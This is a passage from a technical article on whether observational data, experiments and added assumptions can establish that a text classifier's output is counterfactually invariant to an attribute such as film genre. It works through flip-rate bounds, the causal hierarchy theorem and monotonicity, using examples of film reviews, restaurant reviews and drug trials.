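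Proposition 4.5 extends the result from a variable to a predictor, which is the form needed for a text model. For a non-constant f, no independences imply that f is counterfactually invariant, and if f has two outputs, no independences bound its flip rate. Fawkes and Evans derive this from the earlier result, but the two worlds also suggest a direct construction. Since f is not constant, at least two texts give different outputs. In a world where people only ever write one of these two texts, and Z and a coin determine which, as in world A, world B or any mixture of them, the classifier's output behaves exactly like the tone word. So for every non-constant classifier, there is a possible world in which it satisfies all the independences and its output flips for everybody.

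That world may be an absurd account of how people write, but Proposition 4.5 concerns only what independences imply on their own, not how common such worlds are.

### Invariant models have measure zero

Fawkes and Evans also state, in Proposition 4.4, that for discrete variables the invariant models have Lebesgue measure zero among the models that satisfy the independences an invariant model must satisfy. Lebesgue measure extends length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. A line, for example, has measure zero within a plane.

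In the film review example, if the output rates are equal for both genres, two numbers describe a model, p and λ. The possible pairs form a triangle. The output is always negative at one corner and always positive at another, and the third corner is world B. The invariant models, those with λ = p, lie along the edge between the first two corners, and world A is the midpoint of that edge. An edge has no area, so a point chosen at random from the triangle has zero probability of being an invariant model.

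The general proof follows the same idea with more dimensions:

1. Describe each causal model by a list of probabilities, one for every combination of response functions.
2. Write each independence as a polynomial equation in these probabilities.
3. Describe the solutions of the equations by a set of freely varying parameters.
4. Express the flip rate in terms of these parameters. It is a sum of some of the probabilities, so it becomes a ratio of polynomials.
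5. Use the fact that a polynomial is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero.

World B completes the argument because it satisfies the independences and has a positive flip rate. The flip rate is therefore not zero everywhere, so it is zero almost nowhere. The argument assumes a graph in which the attribute Z can affect the output. If no path of arrows leads from Z to the output, every model is invariant and the flip rate is zero everywhere. The argument also assumes that one set of parameters covers all the solutions. If the solutions fell into several separate pieces, each piece would need its own example of a model with a positive flip rate.

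By Proposition 4.6, in almost all discrete causal models, a predictor can be invariant only if it uses no descendants of Z, meaning variables that the attribute affects directly or indirectly. If a predictor does use some descendant D, its output must differ between two values of D for some setting of the other inputs. One can construct a causal model in which Z switches D between those two values while the other inputs stay at that setting. The predictor's output changes in this model, so by the polynomial argument it changes in almost all models. The exceptions for each predictor have measure zero, and because finitely many values allow only finitely many predictors, the exceptions for all of them together also have measure zero.

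Therefore, if the attribute affects every input, only constant predictors are invariant in almost all models. Many people have argued that a person's race or gender influences almost everything a dataset records about them. If so, according to Fawkes and Evans, a decision rule that is counterfactually fair in the strict sense would usually have to treat everyone identically.

### When a "negligible" model is the real one

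"Almost all models" refers to a space of parameters in which the share of each response function can vary freely, not to what we should expect to find in the world. If some mechanism in the world fixes a share at exactly zero, the true model is among the theorem's negligible exceptions.

A classifier can be invariant without being constant even when its input is a descendant of the attribute. Suppose a website prints the film's genre above each review, and the genre affects nothing else. A classifier that skips the heading is invariant, but its output still varies with the rest of the review. Veitch and colleagues built a dataset of this kind by adding artificial suffixes to "the" and "and", and a classifier that deleted the suffixes before reading would have had a flip rate of zero. Fawkes and Evans give a numerical example. When the attribute Z is 0, X is 0 or 1 with equal probability,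 and when Z is 1, X is 2 or 3. Changing Z from 0 to 1 adds 2 to X, so a predictor that checks only whether X is even gives the same answer before and after the change.

Which models count as exceptional also depends on the choice of causal graph. If the whole review is a single variable X with an arrow from Z, then world A is an exception, because its classifier uses a descendant of Z and is still invariant. But the graph could instead have separate variables for the genre word and the tone word, with no arrow from Z to the tone word. The classifier then uses only a non-descendant of Z and is invariant, as Proposition 4.6 predicts for almost all models with that graph. Both graphs describe the same reviewers. World A is typical under the second graph because the arrow from Z to the tone word is missing, and someone has to justify leaving it out from knowledge of how people write.

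The measure-zero result is therefore more convincing for some attributes than for others. An automatic heading changes a known part of the text, and there is good reason to think it has exactly zero effect on the rest. The author's gender or a film's genre can influence the topic, length and choice of words. It is hard to see why such an attribute would have exactly zero influence on everything a useful classifier uses, so the result is more convincing for attributes like these.

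Even then, the theorem gives no information about models that are almost invariant. Under a uniform distribution over the triangle of film-review models, the average flip rate is one third. A flip rate below 5 per cent has a probability of 9.75 per cent, although a rate of exactly zero has a probability of zero. For most practical purposes, a classifier that flips for one reviewer in a thousand is as good as invariant, but the theorem groups it with world B. These percentages depend on the uniform distribution, which there is no particular reason to believe. A different distribution could put most of the probability close to the invariant edge.

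### The same argument in causal discovery

Researchers who infer causal graphs from data have long relied on a similar measure-zero argument, but they draw the opposite conclusion from it. Their methods usually assume faithfulness, meaning that every conditional independence in the data follows from the structure of the graph. This excludes coincidences such as two effects that cancel exactly. In an example from Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, opening a window lets in cold air but also makes a thermostat turn on the heating. If the two effects balance, the room temperature is independent of whether the window is open.

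Meek (1995), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, proved that for discrete variables the unfaithful distributions have Lebesgue measure zero. His proof also relies on the fact that a polynomial equation holds either everywhere or almost nowhere. Parameters drawn at random from a smooth distribution therefore have zero probability of producing an unfaithful distribution. Zhang and Spirtes (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, call this perhaps the most powerful and most frequently used defence of the faithfulness assumption. In the linear models they study, the assumption implies that if two variables have zero correlation, neither directly affects the other.

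For the film reviews, this reasoning favours world A. The tone word is independent of the genre, so by faithfulness there is no arrow from the genre to the tone word, and the classifier is invariant. Fawkes and Evans compare their result with Meek's and conclude that theirs is a reason not to infer invariance from independence alone.

Both theorems are correct, but they compare different sets of models. Without the requirement of equal output rates, the four kinds of reviewer can have any shares that sum to 1, so the possible models fill a three-dimensional tetrahedron. The models with equal rates form the triangle, a flat slice of the tetrahedron with no volume, and the invariant models form one edge of the triangle, which has no area. Meek compares the triangle with the tetrahedron and concludes that equal rates would be a remarkable coincidence if the genre affects the tone. Fawkes and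 Evans compare the edge with the triangle and conclude that invariance would be a remarkable coincidence given equal rates.

The relevant comparison depends on prior beliefs. Suppose an analyst gives a probability of one half to genre having no effect on tone and spreads the other half smoothly over the tetrahedron. Learning that the rates are exactly equal would make this analyst certain that there is no effect, because the smooth part gave equal rates a probability of zero. Another analyst spreads all their belief smoothly over the triangle, without giving "no effect" a separate probability, and is certain that the classifier is not invariant. The two analysts reach opposite conclusions from the same data, so their certainty must come from their starting assumptions.

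Changing the mathematical definition of "typical" doesn't resolve this. Boeken and colleagues extend Meek's result beyond parametric families by showing that the faithful distributions form an open and dense set, which makes them typical in a topological sense. They also warn that a set can be small in one sense and large in another. For example, one well-known subset of the interval from 0 to 1 is nowhere dense, and so topologically negligible, yet has measure one half. Models with infinitely many parameters have no standard counterpart to Lebesgue measure.

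In real data, we only observe rates that are close, never exactly equal. Meek suggested that the interesting problems for learning from data concern near violations of faithfulness. Zhang and Spirtes respond with a stronger assumption, that every correlation the graph allows exceeds a fixed threshold. But distributions that violate such an assumption can occupy a large part of the parameter space. In simulations for *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012), their volume increased significantly as the graph gained cycles (closed loops of connections, ignoring the direction of the arrows).

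Exact cancellation is not always a coincidence. According to *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, evolved systems with mechanisms that keep something in equilibrium are very likely to violate faithfulness. In *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, Weinberger (2023) agrees that such cases should be widespread and that the traditional defences of faithfulness do not cover them, but he does not think they undermine causal inference.

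A text model trained to satisfy an independence resembles the thermostat. Fawkes and Evans note that some researchers recommend penalising a model during training whenever its outputs depend on the attribute in a way that an invariant model's could not. Training then adjusts the model until the dependence disappears from the data, and it can do so by balancing flips in one direction against flips in the other. Because the penalty already explains the equal rates, they are much weaker evidence that the attribute has no effect on the output than they might be for an untrained quantity.

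## Is this a general limit or a quirk of small examples?

The limit is general, although the two worlds of film reviewers contain only a handful of binary variables. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that in almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one level of the causal hierarchy leaves some quantities on the levels above it undetermined. Richer observational data or a better learning method therefore would not remove the difficulty in general.

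### The causal hierarchy theorem

Suppose a researcher has run every possible experiment on a system, with no sampling error, and then builds a causal model that reproduces all the results. If every model that reproduced those results gave the same answers to all counterfactual questions, the researcher could trust the model's answers without knowing whether it was the true one. Bareinboim and colleagues call this case a collapse of the third level to the second. Likewise, the second level collapses to the first if every model that reproduces the observed data gives the same answers about interventions.

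The third level does collapse in some systems. In one of their examples, a fair coin decides X, and Y always equals X. Experiments show that setting X to 1 always makes Y 1, and setting X to 0 always makes Y 0. Because the response involves no chance, every unit must respond in the same way. Experiments would also determine a text model's flip rate if the model returned "positive" for every comedy review and "negative" for every horror film review, whoever wrote them.

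According to the causal hierarchy theorem, the causal models in which any level of the hierarchy collapses, meaning that data from that level answer every question at the level above, have Lebesgue measure zero. The theorem represents each model as a finite list of counterfactual probabilities, and a list drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of coming from one of these models. Observational data never determine all the effects of interventions, because another model always fits the same data but predicts different effects.

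For the step from doing to imagining, the proof slightly alters the true model by taking two noise settings that lead to different potential outcomes and swapping those outcomes with a small probability. In world A, where half of the reviewers are always positive and half always negative, the swap could pick 1 per cent of all reviewers from each half and exchange their outputs on horror films. This turns the chosen always-negative reviewers into horror fans and the chosen always-positive ones into comedy fans. Every rate in every experiment stays the same, but the flip rate rises from zero to 2 per cent.

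### Why invariance needs its own proof

The theorem guarantees that lower-level data leave some higher-level quantity undetermined, but it doesn't identify which one. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, since much of causal inference consists of finding higher-level quantities that lower-level data do determine when combined with a few assumptions.

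The restaurant example with the generous and strict cities contains such a quantity. Half of the diners ate Indian food, and the model returned "positive" for 50 per cent of their reviews. An experiment that gave everyone Indian food would find a rate of 35 per cent. The diners who would have eaten Indian food anyway account for 25 of these 35 percentage points, so the other half, who ate Mexican food, must account for the remaining 10. Therefore, 20 per cent of the diners who ate Mexican food would have received a positive output if they had eaten Indian food. This is a third-level quantity, but the records and the experiment together determine it, even if nobody recorded the city.

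Under a mild condition, the flip rate is not another such quantity. This follows from a result in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) about the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the share of units for which an outcome would occur under one value of a cause but not under the other. For a model with two outputs, this is the share p₊ of units whose output would change upwards. The flip rate is p₊ + p₋, where p₋ is the share whose output would change downwards. Experiments fix the difference p₊ − p₋, so if two causal models agree on every experiment but differ by one percentage point in p₊, they must differ by two percentage points in the flip rate.

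The condition is that, for a group such as the diners who ate Mexican food, the text model returns both outputs among their actual reviews and both among the reviews they would have written of Indian food. If this holds, then for every causal model that fits all the observations and experiments, another fits equally well but has a different p₊. The proof also assumes that no other recorded variable affects the cuisine. In the restaurant example, the positive rates in this group are 50 and 20 per cent, so the condition holds, and the group's flip rate could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent.

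If a classifier is invariant under one of the causal models that fit, then p₊ = 0 in that model. By the lemma, there is another model that fits equally well but has a positive p₊, so some outputs flip. Even a complete set of experiments therefore can't verify that a classifier that meets the condition is invariant.

### What a statistical test can verify

So far, we have assumed that the analyst knows the relevant distributions exactly. For finite samples, Ibeling and Icard use a weaker standard. They treat a hypothesis as a set of probability distributions and call it statistically verifiable if there is a sequence of tests, one for each sample size, that meets two conditions. When the hypothesis is false, the probability that a test declares it true stays below a fixed bound, such as 5 per cent, at every sample size. When it is true, the probability that the test declares it true approaches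 one as the sample grows.

By this standard, we can verify that a coin is biased but not that it is fair. Suppose a test based on 1,000 tosses declared a fair coin fair 90 per cent of the time. It would also declare a coin with a 50.001 per cent chance of heads fair almost 90 per cent of the time, because the two coins produce nearly the same distribution of results over 1,000 tosses. That breaks the 5 per cent bound. With a larger sample, the same problem arises for a smaller bias.

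In topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with closeness, a set is open if everything close enough to any of its members also belongs to the set. Ibeling and Icard use the weak topology, in which two distributions over finitely many outcomes are close if they give every outcome nearly the same probability. The biased coins form an open set, but the fair coin alone does not, because there are biased coins arbitrarily close to it. Earlier work had shown that a hypothesis is verifiable exactly when it is open in this topology. Ibeling and Icard prove the same for experiments, allowing the learner a sample from every conceivable experiment at each step.

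They then show that the set of experimental distributions from which every counterfactual follows is meager, the topological counterpart of having measure zero. A set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region that doesn't overlap the set. A line in a plane is an example. A meager set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. In the spaces they consider, a meager set contains no open region, so neither the set nor any part of it is verifiable.

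It follows that even experiments cannot verify an assumption that would let us infer counterfactuals from experiments in general. If a hypothesis about experimental results guaranteed that those results determined the counterfactuals, every distribution satisfying it would lie in the meager set, so the hypothesis could not be open, as a verifiable hypothesis must be. The corollary explicitly covers the probabilities of causation, two of which add up to the flip rate.

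This argument avoids the dispute over which causal models are typical, because it depends on what tests can achieve and requires no prior beliefs about the models. It covers only statistical evidence, so it doesn't apply to the Amazon reviews with artificial suffixes, where the researchers had written the rule themselves.

### Why data can refute invariance but not verify it

As Ibeling and Icard note, we can verify that two variables are dependent but not that they are independent, for the same reason that we can't verify that a coin is fair. So if we verify a dependence that the causal graph rules out for an invariant model, we have shown that the model is not invariant.

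Suppose that film genre and review text have no common cause. A website has 10,000 reviews of comedies and 10,000 of horror films, and a classifier labels 52 per cent of the comedy reviews and 48 per cent of the horror reviews "positive". The four-point gap is more than five standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The classifier is therefore not invariant to genre, and changing the genre must change its output for at least roughly 4 per cent of reviewers.

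Suppose both rates are 50 per cent. With samples of this size, a 95 per cent confidence interval still allows the true rates to differ by about 1.4 points in either direction. More reviews would narrow this interval, but any flip rate from 0 to 100 per cent would still be consistent with the data, as with the two worlds of film reviewers.

Observational data can refute invariance only if the assumed causal graph is correct. For example, the model that extracts the star rating is invariant, but it returns "positive" more often for Indian restaurants because the city affects both the cuisine and the stars. An analyst who assumed that cuisine and text had no common cause would wrongly conclude from this dependence that the model was not invariant.

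### More data and larger networks

Neural networks can approximate almost any function, and Xia and colleagues prove a similar result for causal models. Their neural causal models are structural causal models whose equations are neural networks and whose noise terms are uniform between 0 and 1. For every structural causal model with finitely many discrete variables, some neural causal model matches it exactly on all three levels of the hierarchy. The obstacle to learning the true causal model from text is therefore not a lack of network capacity.

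The hierarchy theorem still holds for these networks. A neural causal model can reproduce the observed data perfectly but give wrong answers about interventions and counterfactuals. Small networks could represent either world of film reviewers and fit the reviews equally well. So if training produced a model of world A, that would be due to the starting weights or some other feature of the training procedure, not the reviews.

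*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) calculates a minimum error for any method that learns from observations alone. Suppose two causal models fit the observations but disagree on half of the interventions of interest. The learner sees the same data whichever model is true, so it must give the same answers in both cases. Its two error rates therefore add up to at least one half, so at least one of them must be a quarter or more. The general bound is half the largest disagreement between any two models that fit. If the models disagree about situations that never occur in the observed data, a larger sample does not lower the bound.

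They also demonstrate the problem with images of three handwritten digits, in which ink colour was associated with digit size. Convolutional networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out images. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' predictions differed from the shape-based labels in 26 per cent of cases. The held-out images contained the same association as the training images, so perfect accuracy on them could not reveal the failure.

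### The missing information is a coupling

An experiment gives the distribution of outcomes under each intervention separately. A counterfactual also requires a coupling, which matches outcomes under one intervention with outcomes under another. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, uses an invented drug trial to show the difference.

The trial assigns each patient a random dose t between 0 and 10. Health outcomes at each dose follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of

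m(t) = 10 sin(πt/14).

The mean outcome is about 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6, so raising the dose improves health by 1.9 on average. Alice received dose 4 and had an outcome of 5, 2.8 below the mean. What would her outcome have been at dose 6?

In one causal model, the outcome is m(t) + U, where m(t) is the mean outcome at dose t and U is a patient's deviation from it. Alice is 2.8 below the mean at every dose, so her outcome at dose 6 would have been about 6.9. In another model, the sign of U reverses above dose 5, so Alice would have been 2.8 above the mean at dose 6, with an outcome of about 12.6. Since U is distributed symmetrically around zero, reversing its sign doesn't change the distribution of outcomes at any dose, and the two models make identical predictions for every experiment.

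De Lara's third model lets each patient's deviation vary with the dose. The deviations at doses 4 and 6 then have a correlation of about 0.61, and Alice's outcome is no longer certain. The models also give different answers to the question of how many patients would be worse off at dose 6 than at dose 4:

| Patient's deviation at dose 6 | Average gain from dose 4 to dose 6 | Alice's outcome at dose 6 | Patients worse off at dose 6 |
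|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at dose 4 | 1.9 | 6.9 | None |
| Correlated with dose 4 | 1.9 | 8.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 | 1.5% |
| Opposite of dose 4 | 1.9 | 12.6 | 17% |

The film reviews have the same structure. The separate distributions are the positive rates for comedies and horror films, and the coupling is the free parameter λ, the share of reviewers whose output is always negative. World A pairs positive outputs with positive ones, and world B pairs them with negative ones. Since the classifier is known, an assumption about this coupling is an assumption about what the same person would have written about a film in the other genre.

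In an ordinary structural causal model, the coupling is hard to change on its own. For example, multiplying m(t) by a constant in the first drug model changes the experimental predictions but still gives each patient the same rank at every dose. De Lara therefore proposes specifying the experimental predictions and the coupling separately. The analyst first uses the data to find which outcome corresponds to each rank at each dose, then chooses how a patient's ranks at different doses are related, and combines the two. De Lara calls this choice "arbitrary and unfalsifiable" because it doesn't affect the experimental predictions.

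### Are such counterfactuals metaphysical?

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that causal analysis should do without counterfactuals of this kind. As De Lara recounts, he called them "metaphysical" because no observation could prove them false, and he recommended studying only the effects of interventions. Heinze-Deml, Maathuis and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Structure Learning*, make the same point about noise. Nobody can observe the noise under two different interventions at once, so no claim about how the noise under one relates to the noise under the other can be tested. The methods they compare for learning causal graphs do not depend on such claims.

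De Lara accepts that many counterfactuals are unfalsifiable but replies that we need them to define harm, credit and fairness. In the drug trial, whether the higher dose harms anyone depends entirely on the coupling. For a text model, if we gave up counterfactuals, we would have to settle for interventional invariance or equal distributions within groups. A model that screens job applications could then accept half of the applicants whichever gender we assigned to them, even if every applicant would have received the opposite decision had their gender been different. Under Dawid's restriction, we could not describe what is unfair about that.

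The reply gives a good reason to care about counterfactuals, but it doesn't make them testable. It is less clear whether they are untestable in principle. If someone could record U, the influence that determines a reviewer's taste, and genre did not affect U, no chance would remain in the output. Experiments would then determine the counterfactuals, as they do when Y always equals X. Dawid's objection is strongest where some randomness would remain however much we measured.

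### Claims about the inside of a language model

Researchers who study the internals of language models face a similar problem. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that counterfactual claims about these internals are "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If the activations in one layer predict refusal, a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can also conclude that the intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its safeguards.

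The warning also applies to what an activation represents. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method may find a direction in the activations that combines the two. A researcher who edited this direction, believing it represented topic, would also change the sentiment and could not attribute the result to topic alone.

A neural network, unlike a diner, can be run again on the same input with one activation changed and everything else identical, so we can observe the output that was previously counterfactual. Khanzadeh and colleagues use this to test rival accounts of how a network works. They repeatedly run an intervention on which the remaining accounts disagree and discard those that predicted the result incorrectly, stopping when no intervention within a cost limit can separate the rest. If the true account was among the candidates, all the remaining accounts then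 correctly predict the result of every intervention within the limit. On the digit images, this took an average of 13.6 interventions per image. But some networks bypassed a unit that every candidate account relied on, and the resulting guarantees could then fail without warning. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69 per cent of these false guarantees.

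## What do randomised experiments and extra assumptions add?

If an experimenter can assign the attribute to writers at random, the results put an upper bound on a text model's flip rate. The bound is tight if the model gives nearly everyone the same output, but useless if it returns each of two outputs half the time. Finding the exact flip rate usually requires an assumption about what the same person would have written under the other value of the attribute.

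### Bounds from two randomised groups

Suppose a film club randomly sends each member to a comedy or a horror film, and every member writes one review. A classifier labels a share p of the comedy reviews and q of the horror reviews "positive". Because the assignment is random, p and q estimate the shares that would be labelled positive if every member saw the comedy or if every member saw the horror film, respectively.

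Flips in opposite directions cancel in the difference between p and q, so at least |p − q| of the members must flip. For the upper limit, imagine having both potential reviews of every member. There would be p + q positive outputs per member on average, and 2 − p − q negative ones. Each member who flips accounts for one of each, so the flip rate cannot exceed the smaller number:

|p − q| ≤ flip rate ≤ min(p + q, 2 − p − q).

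*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) derives the same interval for a medical treatment, where the flip rate is the share of patients who benefit plus the share who are harmed. *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) proves that p and q alone can't narrow this interval. The flip rate is lowest when the two potential outputs agree as often as p and q allow, and highest when they disagree as often as possible.

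| Positive, comedy (p) | Positive, horror (q) | Minimum flip rate | Maximum flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 2% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| 65% | 35% | 30% | 100% |

If 50 per cent of each group get a positive output, the flip rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, as in the two worlds of film reviewers. If only 2 per cent of each group do, the flip rate can be at most 4 per cent. A finite sample can establish a similarly low limit, although it can't establish that the flip rate is exactly zero. If each group in the sample has 10,000 members and 2 per cent of each get a positive output, sampling error raises the upper limit only to about 4.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

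Even a low maximum flip rate can allow for a serious problem. If a toxicity filter flags 2 per cent of comments in each group, a flip rate of 4 per cent would mean that nobody it flags under one value of the attribute would be flagged under the other. The maximum is zero only if the classifier returns the same output for everyone in both groups.

### Outputs with more than two values

When a model has several possible outputs, the minimum flip rate is the total variation distance between the two groups' output distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' rates for each output. Suppose the outputs are 50 per cent positive, 30 per cent neutral and 20 per cent negative for comedies, and 30, 30 and 40 per cent for horror films. At most 30 per cent of members can get "positive" for both films, because only 30 per cent get it for horror. For the same reason,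 the limits are 30 per cent for "neutral" and 20 per cent for "negative". At most 80 per cent can therefore keep the same output, so at least 20 per cent must flip.

The maximum is below 100 per cent only if the two rates for some output add up to more than 100 per cent. If 70 per cent of comedy reviews and 80 per cent of horror reviews were neutral, at least half of the members would get "neutral" both times, so at most half could flip.

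The same reasoning can bound how often a particular kind of change occurs, such as a drop of two stars in a predicted rating. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) works through a treatment with three ordered outcomes. The two separate distributions imply that between 20 and 50 per cent of units fall from the highest outcome to the lowest, and that between 40 and 70 per cent fall by at least one step.

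If the output is a score between 0 and 1, tiny changes matter little, so it makes more sense to ask how many scores change by more than some tolerance. *What's the Harm?* (2022), a paper on the share of people whom a treatment harms, gives two formulas that cover this case. Suppose 60 per cent of horror reviews score below 0.4, but only 45 per cent of comedy reviews score 0.5 or less. Then at least 15 per cent of members would write reviews that score above 0.5 for a comedy and below 0.4 for a horror film, a fall of more than 0.1.

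### How covariates narrow the range

Facts about the writers can tighten the limits, provided the attribute does not affect those facts. Suppose that, before assigning the films, the club asks half of its members to write about the best thing in the film and half about the worst. The classifier returns "positive" for 98 per cent of the reviews on the first topic and 2 per cent of those on the second, whatever the genre. Over the whole club, it returns "positive" for 50 per cent of the reviews in each genre, and on their own these figures allow a flip rate anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. But within each topic the flip rate can't exceed 4 per cent, so the same limit applies to the whole club.

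In general, the analyst calculates the limits within each group and averages them, weighted by group size. *Treatment Effects on Ordinal Outcomes* (2015) proves that this never widens the interval for the share of people a treatment leaves no worse off, though whether it narrows the interval depends on the groups. Under Dawid and Senn's formula, splitting into groups raises the minimum flip rate only if the attribute's effects have opposite signs in different groups. In the earlier example of two cities where cuisine has opposite effects, the overall rates are equal, but each city's rate changes by 20 points, so splitting by city raises the minimum from zero to 20 per cent.

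Splitting the texts into groups lowers the maximum only if most outputs are positive in some groups and most are negative in others. If 60 per cent of outputs were positive for one topic and 90 per cent for the other, the maximum would be 50 per cent with or without the split.

The covariate must be fixed before the attribute can influence it. Splitting by the length of the finished review would not work, because the members who write long reviews of comedies may differ from those who would write long reviews of horror films.

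Covariates tighten the bounds more in some real trials than in others. *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects* (2024) bounds the share of people whose business profits fell because of microcredit. For a trial in Egypt, covariates narrowed the range from 1–96 per cent to 25–83 per cent. For one in Bosnia, they narrowed it only from 1–94 per cent to 1–92 per cent.

These limits are consistent with the proof that conditional independences alone never bound the flip rate. In the film club, the output is independent of genre within each topic. This would still hold if the rate of positive outputs were 50 per cent for both topics, but the maximum flip rate would then be 100 per cent. The limit is 4 per cent because the topic almost determines the output. When the rates of positive outputs for the two genres are equal within every group, the maximum flip rate is twice the error rate of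 the best guess at the output from the covariates. In the film club, guessing "positive" for one topic and "negative" for the other is wrong 2 per cent of the time, so the maximum flip rate is 4 per cent.

This also shows why the method will often give loose limits. The limits are tight only if facts known before anyone starts writing predict the classifier's output almost perfectly, but people mostly use text classifiers to learn something that only the text reveals.

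### Adding what people would have chosen

One useful covariate is the value of the attribute that a person would have chosen without the experiment. In the example with the generous and strict cities, combining an experiment with ordinary records put the flip rate between 30 and 70 per cent for diners who would choose Mexican food. Diners who would choose Indian food have positive rates of 80 per cent with Mexican food and 50 per cent with Indian food. These rates give the same range for the flip rate, so the range also holds for all diners.

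| Available information | Minimum flip rate | Maximum flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | 30% | 100% |
| Experiment and records of diners' own choices | 30% | 70% |
| Experiment that records each diner's city | 30% | 50% |

Sometimes the added records determine the flip rate exactly. Dawid and Senn rework an example by Mueller and Pearl in which 49 per cent of treated patients and 21 per cent of untreated patients recover, among women and men alike. The trial alone allows any flip rate from 28 to 70 per cent. Records of patients who chose for themselves show that it is 28 per cent for women and 70 per cent for men, the two ends of the range:

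| Patients | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Women who would choose treatment | 27% | 0% |
| Women who would refuse it | 100% | 70% |
| Men who would choose treatment | 70% | 0% |
| Men who would refuse it | 0% | 70% |

The treatment harms no women, but it prevents recovery for 70 per cent of the men who would refuse it. The flip rate is exact here because every row contains a value of 0 or 100 per cent. Dawid and Senn prove that the flip rate can only be narrowed to a range unless every group has a certain outcome under at least one treatment.

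They also doubt that anyone can combine the two kinds of data in this way, because the calculation assumes that the trial and the records cover similar people. In the TARGET study of osteoarthritis drugs, two sub-studies with nearly identical protocols recruited patients who differed in important ways, and outcomes differed between the sub-studies even for patients who took the same drug. Similarly, paid volunteers recruited by a film club may not resemble the people who review films on a website for fun.

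### Which counterfactuals can an experiment sample?

The club could avoid combining datasets by asking members which film they would choose before assigning them one. Each member then supplies a natural choice and a review written under an assigned genre. If the assigned film differs from the member's choice, the review is a counterfactual, since it was written by somebody who would have chosen the other film.

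Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, determine which joint distributions of counterfactuals such designs can sample from. They call a distribution realizable if an experimenter can draw samples from it by physical actions on individual units. Their main assumption is that a unit can go through each causal mechanism at most once. For example, a patient can't undo having taken a drug, and even an antidote may not restore their original state, since they may have developed a tolerance.

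An experimenter may still give different mechanisms different values of the same variable. In one example, a college uses one model to screen applications for admission and another for scholarships. The college can send the same application to the two models under different names, running each model once. If only the name reveals race, this samples both decisions for one applicant under two perceived races. In simulations, the researchers trained 1,000 pairs of classifiers with fairness penalties based on ordinary interventions, and the true counterfactual disparity exceeded five percentage points in nearly half of the runs. Training on the counterfactual measure almost always kept the disparity below that level.

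Even with the most flexible experiments, a joint distribution is realizable only if it does not require the same variable under two different conditions. This applies to the outcomes and to every variable that feeds into them. The flip rate requires two potential texts, X(comedy) and X(horror), from the same member. Running the classifier on both texts would be easy, but the member would have to write twice, starting from the same state of mind.

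When a member reviews a comedy on Monday and a horror film on Tuesday, more than the genre changes. By Tuesday, the member remembers Monday's review and may be in a different mood or tired of reviewing. In the structural causal model, the noise term has changed, and Raghavan and Bareinboim treat such a repetition as a test of a new unit. If the classifier's output changes, the cause may be the genre or something else that changed between the two days.

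Medical researchers use repeated designs of this kind, called cross-over trials, in which each subject receives both treatments in random order. Dawid and Senn describe one in which Shumaker and Metzler gave each subject each of two formulations of a drug twice, so they could separate differences between people from differences between days. A film club could have every member review two comedies and two horror films. If the model's output differed in 12 per cent of the comedy–horror pairs and 11 per cent of the same-genre pairs, day-to-day variation could explain most of the changes.

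That shows how consistent each writer is, which can serve as a covariate, but it is still not the flip rate. If nearly all writers always got "positive" or always got "negative", the maximum flip rate would be low. This conclusion depends on writers staying the same over time and on earlier reviews not influencing later ones.

*Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) goes on to give an algorithm that finds every further counterfactual that can be determined from samples of realizable counterfactuals. The paper also derives bounds for some important counterfactuals that these samples do not determine, and in simulations the counterfactual data made the bounds tighter.

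### Monotonicity

Without both texts from the same writer, calculating an exact flip rate generally requires an assumption. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) notes that even in a randomised trial, the assumptions that would determine a treatment's probability of benefit are "strong, untestable". Data can contradict some of these assumptions but can't confirm that they hold for each individual.

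Monotonicity means that changing the attribute from one value to the other can flip the output in only one direction. For the film club, it could mean that nobody gets "positive" for a horror film and "negative" for a comedy, so the club has no horror fans. Because all flips go the same way, the flip rate equals |p − q|. Rates of 65 and 35 per cent would imply a flip rate of exactly 30 per cent, and equal rates would imply invariance. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) classifies the share of units with the excluded pair of outcomes as a quantity that no trial can measure. The assumption that this share is zero relies on knowledge of the subject.

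Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations*, make this assumption about single words in film reviews, book reviews and online comments. They assume that adding a given word to a sentence either never lowers its label or never raises it, and they infer the direction from the word's average effect. They call the assumption "not strong" because "excellent" would hardly ever make a sentence more negative, but their formula requires that it never does. For each percentage point of flips in the unexpected direction, the flip rate is two points higher than |p − q|, because those flips add one point to the flip rate and also cancel one point of expected flips in p − q.

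Monotonicity is easy to apply to discrete text because it restricts only the model's outputs. Its plausibility depends on the attribute. It may be reasonable for the word "excellent" but is hard to defend for film genre, since some people prefer comedies and others prefer horror.

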